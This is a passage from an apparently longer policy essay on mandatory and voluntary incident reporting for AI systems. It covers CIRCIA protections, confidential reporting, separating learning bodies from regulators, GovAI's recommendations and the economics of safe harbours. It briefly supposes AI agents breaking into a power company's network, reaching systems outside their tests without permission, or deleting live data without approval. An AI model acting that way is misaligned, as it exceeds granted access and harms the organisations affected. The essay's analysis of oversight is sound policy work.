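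This privilege fits voluntary reports much better than compulsory ones. It doesn't cover records that a hospital must keep under another law, and in 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that it didn't protect state-required reports of harmful incidents. A legislature that copied the privilege for AI would have to explicitly extend it to compulsory reports.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, does protect compulsory reports. It will require organisations in sectors such as energy and banking to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The reports go to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and the act gives them three main protections:

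- The public can't obtain them under freedom-of-information law.
- Nobody can use a report in court, or a document written only to prepare it.
- Regulators generally can't use a report to take action against the organisation that filed it.

An organisation gets the protection only if it reports. If it doesn't, CISA can demand the information by subpoena and pass what it learns to regulators and prosecutors.

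CIRCIA's protections don't cover logs that existed before the report, and customers can still sue over the breach itself. The act requires the victim of an attack to report it. If an AI agent broke into a power company's network, the power company would have to report the breach, but the agent's developer wouldn't unless the rules also covered developers. The victim's report would still make it harder for the developer to keep quiet about the incident.

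Nobody knows yet whether these protections lead to franker reports, because the reporting duty hasn't started. CISA missed its legal deadline for the final rule. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), and the review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

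Legal protection can also expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which supports the exchange of information about digital threats among companies and with the government, was due to expire in December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026). Associations of infrastructure operators have asked Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026). A company will hesitate to build a sharing programme if the legal protection it relies on might be gone by the following year.

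### Hiding the name, delaying the news

A report can be anonymous, so that nobody knows who sent it, or confidential, so that the recipient knows who sent it but doesn't disclose it. With confidential reports, like those to NASA, an analyst can call the sender back with questions.

Confidentiality isn't always enough to get people to take part. The US railway regulator set up a near-miss scheme modelled on the one for pilots, and NASA runs both. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, as Wei and Heim note, and some of those left because they thought it didn't work. A participation rate of 3% is poor evidence that the aviation model works well in other industries, though its supporters often cite railways as proof. AI companies might be just as reluctant, and removing names does less to protect developers of advanced models because there are so few of them.

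Delaying publication is a better answer to some worries. A description of a security hole helps attackers until the company has closed it, and is much less dangerous afterwards. A proposed scheme for AI agent incidents called SAFE sets a different deadline for each audience, according to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a software company's newsletter:

| Deadline | What the company does |
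|---|---|
| Immediately | Tells the organisation that the agent affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers whose data or systems were exposed |
| 4 business days | Files a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes preliminary findings |
| 90 days | Says how far the repairs have got |

This order makes sense, since a hacked organisation needs to know long before a researcher does. But TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* points out that SAFE offers companies no legal protection and that the reports would go to the alliance behind the scheme instead of an independent body. Within a month, a company would have to publish findings that plaintiffs could quote, so TinyFish doubts that many would volunteer.

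### One agency to learn, another to punish

A legislature can give learning and enforcement to different agencies, as in aviation. Wei and Heim give a further reason to separate them, which is that regulators sometimes prefer not to collect reports because a long list of failures makes the regulator look bad. FAA managers who discouraged reports near Washington seem to have thought this way.

The National Transportation Safety Board is another model. It investigates accidents but can't regulate anyone. It lets companies take part in its investigations, and they have a good reason to cooperate because they get to see what the investigators find.

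Having a separate regulator and learning body need not double the paperwork for AI developers. The US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then forwards each to the agencies concerned. An AI developer could likewise file one report with a similar centre, which would send the developer's name and the basic facts to the regulator, and the detailed analysis only to the learning body.

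That arrangement still needs firm rules about what information passes between the learning body and the regulator. If the learning body discovers that an AI triage tool is still harming patients, it must tell the regulator which tool it is. INPO already has a similar duty to the NRC, and an AI body could have one for continuing dangers.

Developers could also share incident reports with each other without involving the government. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, have an agreement to share information, but how it works is unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Hospitals that use these companies' models can't tell how much the members have shared or what they have learned from one another.

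### Who loses when reports are sealed

Victims lose the most when incident reports are kept confidential. A job applicant rejected by a faulty AI system may never learn that it was faulty, and the developer's report could be the only record of the fault. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, product makers have often used court secrecy orders and confidential settlements to keep known defects from the public. Sealing incident reports would remove another way to find out about defects. A law could reduce the harm by requiring the company to tell affected people separately, in plain words, what happened to them.

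If incident reports were sealed, researchers could not use them to check anyone's claims. The study that compared Waymo with human drivers depended on crash narratives that NHTSA publishes, and nobody outside INPO can test whether its private ratings predict accidents. Journalists and independent researchers also uncover incidents that companies haven't mentioned, such as Gemini's three hacks. They could still do this without public reports, but they would have less to start from.

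Companies' fears about disclosure are partly justified, because a detailed report may describe unreleased models or weaknesses that others could exploit. But secrecy can also protect attackers. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government that when a company hides a breach, only the hackers know about it.

Careful companies can also benefit from publication. McGregor, of the AI Incident Database, argues in the same article that without good government statistics, the public will blame the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. To prevent this, the statistics have to name companies, because an anonymous industry average wouldn't show the public which ones are careful.

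Regulators need names for a more basic reason. They can't inspect, suspend or recall a system without knowing whose it is.

### How much should a company have to report?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, warned in Bloomberg Government that a sweeping reporting duty would burden developers and deployers and could produce information that isn't very useful. He also thinks it could invite litigation. He would focus on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities.

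US cybersecurity rules show how burdensome reporting can become. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread across 22 agencies and sometimes duplicating one another. CIRCIA was supposed to help, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the drafters had given a lot of attention to fitting its final rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)).

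Near misses are the hardest case because there are so many of them. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents did no harm, and by another estimate there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, a company with 10 harmful incidents a year would have 3,000 near misses. If each report took an hour, reporting them all would take nearly two full-time staff. A large developer could easily afford those staff, but many deployers couldn't.

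Jeanmarie's proposal is closer to Thierer's than their disagreement suggests. She would require reports only of events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and would leave near misses to a voluntary channel. The Frontier Model Forum also favours voluntary channels for near misses and argues that broad mandates can discourage sharing (May 2026 issue brief). Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow.

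Purely voluntary reporting would miss the companies with the most to hide. Requiring companies to report a short list of incidents would be a reasonable compromise. The list could include any case where an agent reaches a system outside its test without permission or deletes live data without approval.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published seven recommendations for policymakers on improving the reporting rules for the most advanced models.

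| Recommendation | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | California's law covers almost nothing short of serious harm |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Lawyers disagree on whether EU law covers incidents in internal tests |
| Investigate serious incidents and near misses independently | Companies chose the scope of the 2026 investigations |
| Trace agents more reliably | A hacked organisation may not know whose agent attacked it |
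| Specify which data developers must keep | Logs can disappear before anyone notices an incident |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Companies fear that others will use their reports against them |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | One developer's report may never reach another |

Tracing agents and keeping data would make hidden incidents easier to discover. Hiding an incident would then be riskier, which would make both fines and legal protection more effective. The safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of reporting. None of the seven measures raises the fine for hiding an incident.

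The last recommendation would help good practice most, because neither the EU nor California requires developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. The recommendation to make near-miss reporting compulsory is the most open to Thierer's objection, unless the list is short.

### Would a safe harbour work?

A safe harbour is a promise that a report made in good faith will not be used, or not fully used, against the reporter. How much it protects the reporter depends largely on who makes it. A regulator can promise not to fine a company, but only a legislature or a court can limit private lawsuits, such as the $10 million in suits that worried the company in the earlier example. California's emergency office receives SB 53 reports while the state is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so developers would want a promise that also binds the state's lawyers.

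Federal policy is unclear. Ketan described the 12-month limit on regulatory liability, but Reuters' account of what seems to be the same task force meeting mentions only options for letting critical infrastructure providers report attacks without fear of legal consequences. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected the idea of the government acting as a liability shield for AI companies (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

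A broad safe harbour for companies that report incidents could stop victims from suing over the harm itself. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a narrower one, which would protect companies only from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme. Suppose that a company would face $10 million in liability if it reported an incident, $7 million from the harm and $3 million from admissions in the report. A narrow safe harbour would remove only the $3 million, so with a 30% chance of being caught and a $1 million fine, the company would still keep quiet.

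The safe harbour could work alongside other changes. If better tracing and record-keeping raised the chance of discovery to 60%, staying silent would save the company 40% of the $7 million on average, or $2.8 million. A $5 million fine for silence would cost it $3 million on average, so it would report, and victims could still sue for the full $7 million. This is a good argument for adopting GovAI's recommendations on tracing and data along with the safe harbour, and for raising the fine.

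Regulators would have to keep the power to order repairs and suspend a dangerous system, even if they gave up fines. Protection from fines should also cover only what the company discloses. Cruise could then have claimed it for the collision it reported, but not for dragging the pedestrian, which it left out. Researchers and journalists could get a version of the report without names within weeks and the full report after a few years, once the company had fixed the fault and the technical secrets were out of date.

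A pilot also has to produce evidence that it worked. The share of eventually public incidents that companies reported before an outsider revealed them would be a better measure than the number of reports, since companies might file trivial reports to gain protection. If that share rose from 6 of 20 before the pilot to 14 of 20 during it, the safe harbour would probably deserve an extension. The regulator would have to publish when it received each report, but could keep the contents confidential.
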